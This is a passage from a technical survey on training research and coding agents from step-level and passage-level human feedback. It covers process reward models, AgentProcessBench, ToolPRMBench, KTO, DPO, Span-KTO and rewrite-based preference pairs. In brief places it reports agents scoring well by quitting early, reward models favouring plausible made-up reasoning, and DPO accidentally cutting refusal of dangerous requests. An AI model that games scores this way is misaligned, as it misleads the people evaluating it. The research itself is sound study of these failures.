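Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected step labels for grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in a model's solution, which gave 9,856 labels after cleaning. The team then had reward models choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with a reward model trained on step labels, and 14.8% of the time with one trained only on whether final answers were right.

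Process feedback mattered more for the reasoning behind correct answers. At least 12.4% of the correct answers from a model trained only on final answers came with faulty reasoning, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on process feedback. These rates are based on 200 solutions per model and vary considerably with how strictly one counts disagreements between annotators, but the gap is large.

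Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed annotators solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each of these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a simulation that used labels from a large reward model instead of human annotators, choosing solutions at random required about 2.6 times as many labels as a similar selection method to achieve the same performance.

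On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, and choosing the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results when the team trained smaller models on the same solutions.

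Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Uesato's to the amount of data. They argue that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels, and that more step labels do better. If that also holds for search agents, existing vote datasets may be too small for step votes to outperform outcome votes. PRM800K has more than 600 times as many labels as *Deep Research Comparator* has step votes.

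### Why search steps are harder to label

Both mathematical datasets mostly stop at the first mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues also compute their loss only on the steps up to and including the first error, because it becomes unclear what "correct" means once a solution has gone wrong. In the drug trajectory, that would mean training on steps 1 to 3 and discarding the upvote for opening the trial report.

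A search agent can recover from a bad step by trying another query, so Kim and colleagues keep the labels of all later steps. On one set of questions that require combining facts from several pages, they counted 2,945 runs in which their agent's first search missed the page it needed and a later search found it. The agent answered correctly in 52.8% of these runs.

Labels for search steps can also go out of date, unlike labels for lines of algebra. The same query may return different pages next month, so whether the agent opened the best result depends on what the search engine returned that day. Often there is no single best step. For example, an agent looking for the drug trial could reasonably start with a trial registry, a medical database or a recent review.

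Reward models built for mathematics transfer poorly. Kim and colleagues generated 128 runs for each question in three question sets and had different reward models choose among them. With *VersaPRM* and a model made for mathematics, the choices got worse as the number of candidates grew, and were often worse than taking the most common answer. The likely reason is that these models check whether reasoning is coherent but not whether a document supports it, and a larger pool contains more reasoning that is plausible but made up.

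Their own reward model, trained on labels written by a language model, did better. Using its scores to weight the votes for each answer beat picking the most common answer on all three sets, by 1.6 to 4.9 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Picking the highest-scoring run was clearly better than picking the most common answer on one set and about equal on the other two. Even a reward model made for search may be unreliable when used alone to pick an answer.

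### AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench*, published in March 2026, is the nearest counterpart to PRM800K for agents. Trained annotators labelled all 8,509 steps in its 1,000 trajectories, which came from five models attempting the same 200 tasks. In half of the trajectories, the models answer questions that require searching, and in the rest they call software functions or serve simulated customers.

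| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct and clearly moves the task forward | Reading a result correctly; noticing and fixing an earlier error |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little effect | A valid link that fails to load; restating the plan |
| −1 | Incorrect or harmful | Misreading a result; inventing evidence; repeating a failed action unchanged |

Under an error-propagation rule, later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. In the drug trajectory, step 3 would get −1, and step 4 would get +1 because it opens the trial report, which replaces the weak source. Step 5 would get −1 for misreading the figure, and step 6 would also get −1 because it builds the report on that figure.

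The rule prevents an agent from getting credit for competent work on a false premise, but it also means that a label no longer describes one step alone. To predict the −1 at step 6, a reward model has to find the mistake at step 5. Ordinary readers don't follow such a rule, so mixing their votes with these labels would give the model two conflicting definitions of a bad step.

#### How reliable the labels are

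The two annotators of each trajectory agreed 89.1% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.767) and settled their disagreements by discussion. Early trials had shown that people labelled complex tasks inconsistently, so the team gave the annotators official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. The final labels matched the models' suggestions on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators did not just copy them.

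Still, both annotators saw the same suggestions, which may have raised their agreement. To test this, other annotators relabelled 100 trajectories without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The team concludes that the suggestions mainly made the work easier and introduced little bias. The five-point drop is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a modest bias. Readers who vote casually, without training or an official solution, will probably agree with each other less often than these annotators did.

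#### What the labels show about agents

On GAIA, a set of difficult research questions, 80.9% of the steps in successful runs were labeled positive and 12.4% negative. In failed runs, 27.1% were positive and 62.6% negative, partly because the error-propagation rule turns one mistake into many negative labels. A run can succeed despite some bad steps, but taking the product or minimum of its step scores makes that success hard to recognize.

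Selecting runs by their mean step score has a different weakness, because it could favour agents that stop too soon. The smallest of the five agents often gave up early on hard tasks, before making many mistakes, so it had a relatively high share of positive steps even though it solved the fewest tasks.

#### Models as judges of steps

The team asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps and found the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The best open model scored 68.5% and 52.0%. The two models whose errors the team examined labeled too many steps positive and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labeled positive. It may only become clear several steps later whether a search was useful.

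After reinforcement learning on the human labels for 800 of the trajectories, a model's accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. This is encouraging for step votes because 800 trajectories of average length contain only about 6,800 labels. But each task appears in five trajectories, so unless the split kept each task's trajectories together, the model had been trained on other attempts at the test tasks.

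#### Choosing the best of eight runs

The most practical test used step labels to choose one of eight runs for each GAIA question. Five models acted as judges, and the table shows how often the chosen run was correct.

| Judge | First run judged successful | Most positive steps | Highest share of positive steps | Judged successful, then ranked by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 37.7% | 41.5% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
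| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 35.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, standard | 47.2% | 37.7% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 56.6% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 49.1% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Taking the most common answer, without any judge, was right 49.1% of the time. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%.

For all five judges, the share of positive steps worked better than their number, as expected if counting favours long runs. Combining step and outcome judgements also worked better than outcome judgements alone for every judge. Step labels seem to help most in choosing among runs that already look successful. Used on their own, they did better than choosing the most common answer with only two of the five judges.

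The numbers are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had only 53 questions. If so, the gain from 56.6% to 64.2% is four questions, and a single comparison is weak evidence. The pattern across judges is more convincing.

The effect of the error-propagation rule also varied by judge. When three judges labelled each step independently instead of applying the rule, the combined method's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with standard DeepSeek, but fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek's reasoning version and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini. The team suggests that the rule helps only judges that can reliably trace how an error spreads.

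### ToolPRMBench and pairs of actions

Annotators can compare two possible next steps instead of labelling steps one by one. They then only have to decide which step is better, not how good a step must be to deserve an upvote. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) is a test built from 984 such pairs, each with the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible but incorrect one.

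Li and colleagues made the pairs from runs of agents that call software functions, using two methods. In the first, they followed a known correct run up to a certain point, had a model propose the next action, and kept the proposal as the pair's incorrect action if it differed from the reference. In the second, a model attempted the whole task, and when it failed, another model found the first mistake and wrote a correction.

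Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action can differ from the reference and still be fine, so they used three language models to judge whether the reference action was strictly better. They kept a pair if all three models judged that it was, discarded the pair if none did, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 pairs the models had checked, people agreed with the models on 96%.

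The existing reward models for mathematics and web browsing did about as well on this test as guessing, which gets 50%. Their averages ranged from 49.2% to 52.8%. GPT-5 averaged 74.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 75.1%. The best result, 78.6%, came from a model with only 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues had trained on similar pairs.

That last result is less impressive when broken down by part. The small model was trained on examples from two of the test's four parts. It scored 86.4% on one of those, where GPT-5 and Claude scored about 45%, but it scored below both of them on the two parts it had not trained on. A small specialized reward model may therefore be excellent for tools it was trained on and mediocre for others.

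GPT-5 and Claude did worse than chance on one part, which is odd because they had also helped to check the labels. One possible reason is that many of the pairs in that part came through the human check. Another is that a model agrees more readily when the question already names the supposedly better action. Some of the tools also have unusual rules. One command, for example, could copy files only within the current folder, so the right next action was to change folders first.

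Li and colleagues also used the models to choose among eight candidates on two of the tasks. Models that scored higher on the test generally improved the results more, while those that scored below 50% often made the results worse than using no reward model.

Existing step votes rarely form pairs that compare two actions in the same situation. Two agents working on the same question soon have different histories, so an upvote on one agent's fourth step and a downvote on the other's apply to different situations. To collect such pairs, a platform would have to pause the agent at a step and show the reader two alternatives.

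### From highlights to rewards

A reward model must score reports that nobody has read, and these have no highlights. Developers therefore usually divide the text into sentences or clauses, which every report has, and label each one based on readers' highlights.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They put a separator before each unit, and the reward model predicts at each separator whether the next unit contains an error. During reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward on the unit's last token (a word or part of a word). The other tokens get no reward of this kind, though the training algorithm passes some of the credit back to earlier tokens.

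#### Ragged boundaries

In the drug report, one reader may mark "recover faster", another the whole sentence, and a third a sentence and a half. Wu and colleagues found little agreement on the exact boundaries of errors. But when they asked only whether a clause or sentence contained an error, two annotators agreed on 83% of clauses for irrelevant or repetitive text and on 92% of sentences for factual mistakes.

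They therefore count a unit as faulty if any part of a highlight overlaps with it. For irrelevant or repetitive text, they also drop highlights shorter than five words, most of which carried little information or came from overly strict annotators. Neither rule suits all votes. The first would mark a sentence as faulty if a highlight from the previous sentence ran three words into it. The second, if applied to factual errors, would drop a highlight on a wrong two-word figure such as "2.1 days". Assigning each short highlight to the sentence that contains most of it would handle both cases.

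A reader may highlight and downvote a whole paragraph because of one bad sentence, and copying the downvote to every sentence would mislabel the good ones. A developer could instead train on the whole highlighted passage, but the reward model would later have to score new reports in which no one has marked the passages to score.

#### Unmarked text

Wu and colleagues could treat unmarked text as free of errors because they had told annotators to mark every error. The exception was text already marked as irrelevant, which annotators did not check for factual errors. The training loss for the factual reward model therefore excludes these sentences unless they are also marked with a factual error.

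Passage votes leave far more text unjudged than step votes do. *Deep Research Comparator* has fewer than two per report. In the drug report, passage 1 gives the wrong answer and passage 4 lists the side effects correctly, yet neither has a vote. Labelling both as neutral would treat a serious error the same as correct work, so the loss should skip passages without votes, as it does for steps.

If developers skip passages without votes, the reward model learns only from text that provoked a reaction, but it later has to score ordinary text too. Developers can reduce this problem by asking readers to judge some randomly chosen passages.

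### The experiment by Wu and colleagues

In the experiment, T5-large, a tiny model by current standards, answered ambiguous factual questions in a few sentences. It received the relevant Wikipedia passages, so it did no searching. The 15 annotators had passed a qualifying task and marked errors according to written rules, so their feedback was closer to labels from trained annotators than to votes.

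Wu and colleagues first trained the model on 1,000 answers written by people. Annotators then marked the errors in one of its answers to each of another 2,853 questions, and the researchers trained three reward models on these marks.

| Reward model | Unit it scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Clause | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 77.8% |
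| Missing information | Whole answer | 70.9% (choosing the more complete of two) |

For comparison, the same annotators chose between whole answers. A reward model trained on those choices predicted only 57.2% of them correctly, hardly better than guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that people judge a specific fault more consistently than overall quality. Marking errors and choosing between answers each took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question.

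The reward for each token t combines the three models:

r(t) = Σ w × R(unit ending at t) − β × ln(P(t)/P₀(t))

R is the score that a reward model gives to a unit ending at that token, and w is that model's weight. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. P and P₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the token, and β sets the strength of the penalty. R is +1 or −1 for both relevance and facts, which have weights of 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. If passage 3 of the drug report were a single clause, relevant but false, its last token would receive 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 before the penalty.

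#### Results

In human evaluations of 200 answers, the model trained on these rewards made fewer errors of both marked types than one trained on choices between whole answers. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Annotators preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the other model's in 24.5% (49 answers), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

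The experiment is therefore good evidence that marking errors reduces them, but weak evidence that readers prefer the result. It also doesn't isolate the effect of marking passages, because the two methods differed in the questions annotators answered as well as in the size of the text they judged.

Another experiment in the same paper does isolate the effect of smaller units. A model learned to avoid toxic language using rewards from an existing automatic toxicity scorer instead of new human feedback. In one version, it received a reward after each sentence, based on how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. In the other, it received a single reward at the end. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.081 with rewards per sentence and 0.130 with a single reward. The model also improved faster with rewards per sentence.

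#### Why separate reward models matter

The three rewards conflicted. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the source passages. When they removed the factuality reward, answers became short and direct but contained many made-up claims. Changing the weights had milder effects of the same kind. Halving the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers about 46% longer, and also more complete and more factual.

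A plain passage vote cannot provide this control. The downvote on passage 3 does not show whether the reader found the claim false, irrelevant or badly sourced, so a reward model trained on such votes combines these objections into one score with fixed, unknown weights. CH-Wang and colleagues collected explanations with each marked passage. A developer could gain more control by sorting these explanations into types and training a reward model for each type.

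The reward model for facts also needs the evidence. Wu and colleagues gave their factuality model the source passages along with the answer, while their relevance model received only the question and the answer. A reward model given only the drug report can't detect that 2.1 days should be 0.4. It would also need the trial report and, for a long report with dozens of sources, a way to find the right page for each sentence.

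## Fine-tuning the agent directly on votes

Direct fine-tuning trains the agent on the votes without a reward model. The main methods differ in how they treat downvoted text. Imitation ignores it, weighted imitation trains on it with a lower weight, KTO makes it less probable, and DPO lowers its probability relative to a preferred output for the same input.

### Imitating only approved text

The simplest method trains the agent to reproduce whatever readers upvoted:

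loss = −mean of ln π(token)

Here π(token) is the probability that the policy assigns to a token given everything before it, and the mean covers only the approved tokens. In the drug trajectory, the loss would cover steps 1 and 4 and passage 2. Everything else stays in the model's context but does not contribute to the loss.

The loss also has to leave out text that the agent did not write. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents with 9 and 27 billion parameters and excluded the output of search tools from the imitation loss. Otherwise, an agent would spend much of its training learning to predict web pages.

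Imitation cannot use the downvote on step 3. If the agent already tends to rely on press releases, it will keep doing so unless training it to open trial reports happens to replace that habit.

### Weighting the imitation by vote

A developer can instead keep all the text and give each token a weight w that depends on the vote:

loss = −mean of w × ln π(token)

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) set w to 1.2 for approved text, 1.0 for neutral text and 0.8 for rejected text. This adds almost no computation, but any positive weight, however small, still trains the agent to reproduce rejected text. With these weights, the agent's probability of relying on the press release would still rise, but more slowly than its probability of opening the trial report.

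A negative weight would push down the probability of rejected text, but the loss would have no minimum. As π(token) approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training could always improve the loss by making the same rejected words even less likely, while damaging everything else the model has learned. A usable method therefore needs a penalty that levels off.

### KTO, which learns from single votes

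Kahneman-Tversky Optimization has such a penalty. It starts from a quantity that compares the policy with the reference model:

r(y) = ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to a whole output y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. At the start of training, r is zero for every output. It reaches 0.69 when training has doubled an output's probability and −0.69 when training has halved it. Researchers call r the implied reward, because training should raise it for good outputs and lower it for bad ones.

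Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, gave the loss for a single vote:

upvote: λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

downvote: λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. It is steep in the middle and flattens toward 0 and 1 at the ends, so the loss stays between 0 and λ. β controls how soon the curve flattens, and λ₊ and λ₋ set the weights of upvotes and downvotes.

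The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the formula, z is that reference point. In theory, it is the average implied reward of the policy's own outputs, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If training raises the probability of an upvoted output crudely, z rises too and the loss hardly improves. To lower the loss further, the model has to learn what makes that output better than others.

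Computing z exactly would mean generating many new outputs at every stage of training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They match each input in a small batch with the output that belongs to another input, average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative.

#### Why single votes suit KTO

Readers of a trajectory vote on steps one at a time. For example, a reader might approve of step 4 and disapprove of step 3 without seeing an alternative to either. KTO can use such votes as they are.

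It can also correct for lopsided votes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make the total weight of the good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. *Deep Research Comparator* collected 1,068 upvotes and 216 downvotes on steps. By this rule, each downvote should count 3.3 to 4.9 times as much as an upvote.

In one test of KTO, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples, adjusted the weights, and still got a better model than with DPO on the full data. In another, they kept only one answer per question, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. The resulting model's answers beat a set of reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so we can safely conclude only that KTO did about as well with far less data. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and the task was ordinary chat,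 not research.

The flat ends of the curve limit the damage from mistaken votes. When a vote strongly contradicts what the policy has learned so far, the slope is close to zero and the vote changes little. This helps if the vote was a slip, but KTO also discounts correct votes that are hard to learn from. For example, if earlier training had made the agent far more likely to rely on press releases, the downvotes needed to correct that behaviour could have very little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data when this is a concern.

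### DPO, which learns from pairs

Direct Preference Optimization needs two outputs for the same input, A and B, of which people preferred A:

loss = −ln σ(β[r(A) − r(B)])

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss from the usual goal of training with a reward model, which is to maximize the reward minus β times the policy's drift from the reference model. The best policy for that goal takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives:

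reward(y) = β × r(y) + a constant that depends only on the input

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels, leaving the loss above. Comparing the policy with its reference model already gives a reward, so training needs no separate reward model.

At the start of training, r is zero for both outputs and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training raises r(A) to 2 and lowers r(B) to −1, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.3) = 0.554. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

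The constant cancels only when both outputs respond to the same input, so votes on different steps don't form pairs. Making a pair requires generating a second output at the same point or correcting the rejected output, as in *ToolComp*.

The closest comparison of KTO and DPO for search agents is by Chen and colleagues. Their labels, which were not reader votes, marked a whole trajectory as desirable if it was complete and its answer agreed with the evidence it had retrieved, and as undesirable if it had faults such as a wrong answer, an unsupported conclusion or pointless searching after the agent had found enough. KTO used these labels directly, while for DPO the team paired good trajectories with typical failures from the same pool. KTO produced the better agent, and the team used it for the next stage of training. They caution that the two methods received the data in different forms,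 so the result does not show that the KTO loss itself is better.

### The Qwen Team's study of engineers' replies

The largest test of this kind of training, in section 4 of *The Verification Horizon*, is on coding. Its feedback consists of judgements that a model inferred from what users wrote, not explicit votes. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior software engineers at its company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The trajectories contain 535,737 rounds, each consisting of one user message and everything the assistant did in response.

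#### Turning replies into labels

Engineers rarely rate an assistant, but their next message often shows what they thought of its last response. "Do it" after a proposed plan signals approval, while "Still doesn't work" or an error message pasted without comment signals rejection. A language model, Qwen-Plus, labelled every reply in each conversation as positive, neutral or negative. It had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when the label was unclear. It separately recorded whether the user's criticism was fair, since an engineer may blame the assistant for following instructions correctly.

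Excluding opening messages, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. There were nearly six negative labels for each positive one, whereas readers in *Deep Research Comparator* gave five upvotes for each downvote on steps. Positive labels are probably rare because satisfied engineers move on to the next request. Pooling the two kinds of data without reweighting them would teach the model that the source of the feedback predicts quality.

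The labels seem plausible but not well tested. The model rated 98.9% of the users' judgements as reasonable. It labelled 60.8% of rounds negative in trajectories that it considered failures, and 7.6% in those it considered successes. But the same model produced all of these ratings and labels, so their agreement mainly shows that it was consistent. A comparison with the engineers' own opinions would have been much stronger evidence.

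Pairing would also waste much of the data. If every trajectory has one opening message, there are about 96,000 positive or negative labels, but the team counted only 9,253 contrasting pairs ready for preference training.

#### How Span-KTO works

The team adapted KTO to parts of a trajectory and called the result Span-KTO. A span is the agent's whole response to one request, which may include dozens of actions. In the drug example, all six steps and the report would form a single span. The name could mislead readers of other work on feedback, where a span is usually a short passage.

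The implied reward of a span S adds up the changes in all its tokens:

r(S) = Σ [ln π(token) − ln π₀(token)]

The reference point z is a running average of the spans' own rewards. After each batch, the program updates it with a decay factor α between 0 and 1:

new z = α × old z + (1 − α) × mean r in the batch

The loss for each span is then:

approved: −λ₊ × σ(β(r − z))

rejected: −λ₋ × σ(−β(r − z))

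These are the KTO losses without the constant λ, so the values are negative and lower is still better. Suppose that β and both values of λ are 1, and z is 0.1:

| Span | r | r − z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.5 | 0.4 | −σ(0.4) = −0.599 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | 0.2 | −σ(−0.2) = −0.450 |

The best possible loss is −1. The rejected span has the worse loss because training has made it about 35% more probable than it was in the reference model. The slope of the loss with respect to r is −0.240 for the approved span and 0.248 for the rejected one, so the next update raises the probability of the approved span and lowers that of the rejected span with almost equal strength.

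Neutral text gets the ordinary imitation loss. That makes sense for these conversations, because a user who moves on without complaint has often accepted the work. When votes on research are optional, though, this loss would also train the agent to imitate mistakes that nobody voted on, such as the misread figure at step 5. A developer should leave steps without votes out of the loss, as in training a reward model, or train the agent to imitate only the ones that someone has checked.

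#### Results

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, the agent fixed 54.2% of the bugs after plain imitation of all the trajectories and 59.8% after Span-KTO. On Aone-bench, an internal test, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The gap was smallest on OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow the instructions of the software around them. There, plain imitation scored 62.3%, weighted imitation 67.0% and Span-KTO 67.4%.

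The team also varied the treatment of text that users had rejected. The scores below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Treatment of rejected text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Discard it (weight 0) | 37.2% |
| Imitate it at half weight (0.5) | 35.1% |
| Imitate it at slightly reduced weight (0.8) | 44.4% |
| Imitate it like all other text (1.0) | 41.8% |
| Make it less probable (Span-KTO) | 47.8% |

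Discarding rejected responses did more harm than imitating them. The team attributes this to the amount of useful material these responses still contain. This is plausible because one negative label covers a whole response, and most of its actions may have been sensible. But if rejected text is useful, giving it half weight should have worked better than discarding it, and it worked slightly worse. Some of the variation in the table is probably chance.

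Discarding whole trajectories that ended in failure also brought no significant gain, which suggests that this common way of filtering training data for search agents may not help.

Span-KTO improved the agent's behaviour most when the agent failed to fix the bug. In those cases, a grading model scored its efficiency 34.5% higher and its communication 26.5% higher. When the agent succeeded, scores for six kinds of behaviour rose by only 0.5% to 6.8%. The agent apparently learned to stop retrying pointlessly and to explain what had gone wrong. For a search agent, the equivalent would be to report that no trial exists instead of searching indefinitely or making one up.

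The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The team tried three values of β, used the benchmarks to choose the best, 0.01, and reported its results on those same benchmarks. All three values beat plain imitation, but at 0.02 the average was 43.8%, slightly below the best result for weighted imitation. Most of the advantage seems to have come from the second pass through the data. In a separate test, the best average within the first pass was 42.2%, hardly better than the 41.8% for plain imitation.

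The same test varied the weight of rejected spans. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 reduced the average from 42.2% to 40.5%, even though negative labels far outnumbered positive ones. This seems to conflict with the advice of Ethayarajh and colleagues to balance positive and negative labels. But lowering the weight also increased the share of the total loss that came from imitating neutral text. Raising the weight of approved spans would have been a cleaner test.

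### What summing does to long spans

Because the implied reward is a sum over tokens, it grows with the length of the text. If training has raised every token's probability by about 1%, which adds 0.01 per token, the reward is 0.5 for a span of 50 tokens and 20 for a span of 2,000. With β at 1 and z at 0.1, the slope of the loss is about 0.24 for the short span and about two billionths for the long one, so the long span has practically stopped influencing the training.

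This does little harm if users approved the long span, because its probability has already risen. If they rejected it, its probability has risen when it should have fallen, and training can no longer correct the error. The reference point does not fix this, because all spans share it. When every token has drifted by the same amount, long spans end up far above the average and short ones below it, whatever their quality.

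A small β stretches the curve. At β = 0.01, β(r − z) is about 0.2 for the long span, which is near the steepest part. That probably helps explain why 0.01 worked well for the Qwen Team. However, a small β also scales down the gradient from every span, and the team's results were worse at 0.005.

The right β depends on how far training moves the tokens' probabilities as well as on how many tokens there are. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.1 on entire search trajectories and still found KTO useful, but their very low learning rate kept changes to the model small. Another solution would be to divide each reward by the number of tokens. This would put the rewards for a search query and a ten-page report on the same scale, though each token in the report would count for much less.

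Votes on single steps largely avoid the problem, since a thought and its action are short. They would also give training a more precise target than the Qwen Team had.

### Rewriting the passages that readers dislike

Passage votes pose a different problem for direct fine-tuning. Training on a downvote for passage 3 of the drug report can make the agent less likely to repeat the passage's claim, but it doesn't show the agent what to write instead. CH-Wang and colleagues solved this by having the model rewrite each disliked passage and then training it to prefer the new version.

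#### From highlights to pairs

The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Each question came with one document, such as a news article, a Wikipedia page or a set of reviews, so the model did no searching. Four annotators, who followed instructions rather than voting casually, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better of two answers. Across 277 answers, they marked 1,303 passages as disliked and only 145 as liked.

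The model then received its own answer, the source document and all the annotator's comments. It fixed the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and wrote out the full answer after each fix, so an answer with five disliked passages became a chain of six versions. Every two consecutive versions formed a preference pair, with the later version as the winner.

Such a pair shows fairly precisely what to learn. Everything before the edit is the same in both versions, so its contributions to r(A) and r(B) cancel in the DPO loss, and training acts only on the edited passage and what follows it. Two independently written answers differ almost everywhere, which makes it hard to tell which differences mattered. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue for minimal revisions for this reason in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Among the datasets they compared,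 their best results came from 32,000 answers that GPT-4 had lightly revised.

Annotators took 455 seconds on average to highlight passages, give reasons and choose between two answers, compared with 419 seconds to make the choice alone. The difference is small because reading the question and both answers takes most of the time in either case. The researchers got about ten pairs instead of one, but these pairs give less information than ten independent choices because many of them come from the same answer.

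#### Results

Seven versions of the model answered 40 new questions, and human judges compared their answers. The researchers converted 263 such comparisons into Elo ratings, on which a 169-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of the time.

| Training data | Elo rating | 95% interval for the difference from the best |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
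| Choices between two whole answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and its final rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Edits one at a time, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Edits one at a time, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | Best |

Editing one passage at a time beat ordinary choices between answers, but the interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage could be negligible or very large. An automatic judge gave a similar ranking over 2,898 comparisons, with a clearer gap of between 207 and 291 points. Together, the two results make a real advantage likely.

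The benefit of working one passage at a time is much less certain. Pairing the original answer with its final rewrite did almost as well, and a developer can produce that rewrite in a single request. The most important factors seem to be that the feedback leads to a clearly better answer and that the model learns from the contrast between the two. Training the model only to imitate the final rewrites brought no improvement.

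The experiment's conditions were more favourable in several ways than learning from optional votes on research reports would be. The annotators gave reasons, and the model used them in its rewrites. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test how well the model would do if it had to guess why a reader disliked a passage. The source was also a single document. To correct passage 3 of the drug report, the agent would need the trial report, and if it misread the table again, the "improved" passage would contain the wrong figure. Finally, the experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model, which has much more room for improvement than the strongest current models. Nobody knows whether the method would work on those.

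Annotators also rarely marked the same passages. This affects how developers interpret the votes, but they could still train on each annotator's comments separately.

#### Collapse under plain DPO

When CH-Wang and colleagues trained on the edited pairs with ordinary DPO, the model's output sometimes broke down completely. They compared four losses on separate validation data. DPO was the best for choices between whole answers, but for every kind of edited pair the best was APO-down, one of the losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had proposed:

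loss = σ(βr(A)) − σ(β[r(A) − r(B)])

Minimizing the first term lowers the probability of the preferred version, A. Minimizing the second increases A's margin over B, so B's probability falls even further. Lowering A's probability may suit chains of edits, because every version except the last still contains passages the annotator disliked. CH-Wang and colleagues consider the right loss for such data an open question.

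### When training makes the preferred answer less likely

One possible cause of the collapse is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable during training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B). In the earlier calculation, r(A) was 2 and r(B) was −1, which gave a loss of 0.554. If r(A) were −3 and r(B) were −6, the difference and the loss would be the same, but the preferred answer would be one-twentieth as probable as it was at the start. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has judged.

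Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can shift probability to the opposite of what people wanted. They trained small models to answer a question with "No" rather than "Never". In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so moving a model away from "Never" can also move it away from refusal altogether.

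The same thing happened with longer answers. The researchers tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests, using pairs of its own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and the model learned to prefer one over the other. But its refusal rate on these requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The two versions in a preference pair made from an edited passage are similar by design, so these pairs may be especially prone to displacement. But Razin and colleagues found that similar wording, measured by the number of characters that differed, did not predict which pairs caused displacement, while a measure based on the model's internal representations of the two answers did. Displacement therefore probably caused the collapse that CH-Wang and colleagues saw, but this has not been established.

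The most effective remedy was to train on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar by the internal measure, which raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an imitation loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. A third option is a loss that controls whether each answer's probability rises or falls. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed one such loss, APO-zero, to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the other.

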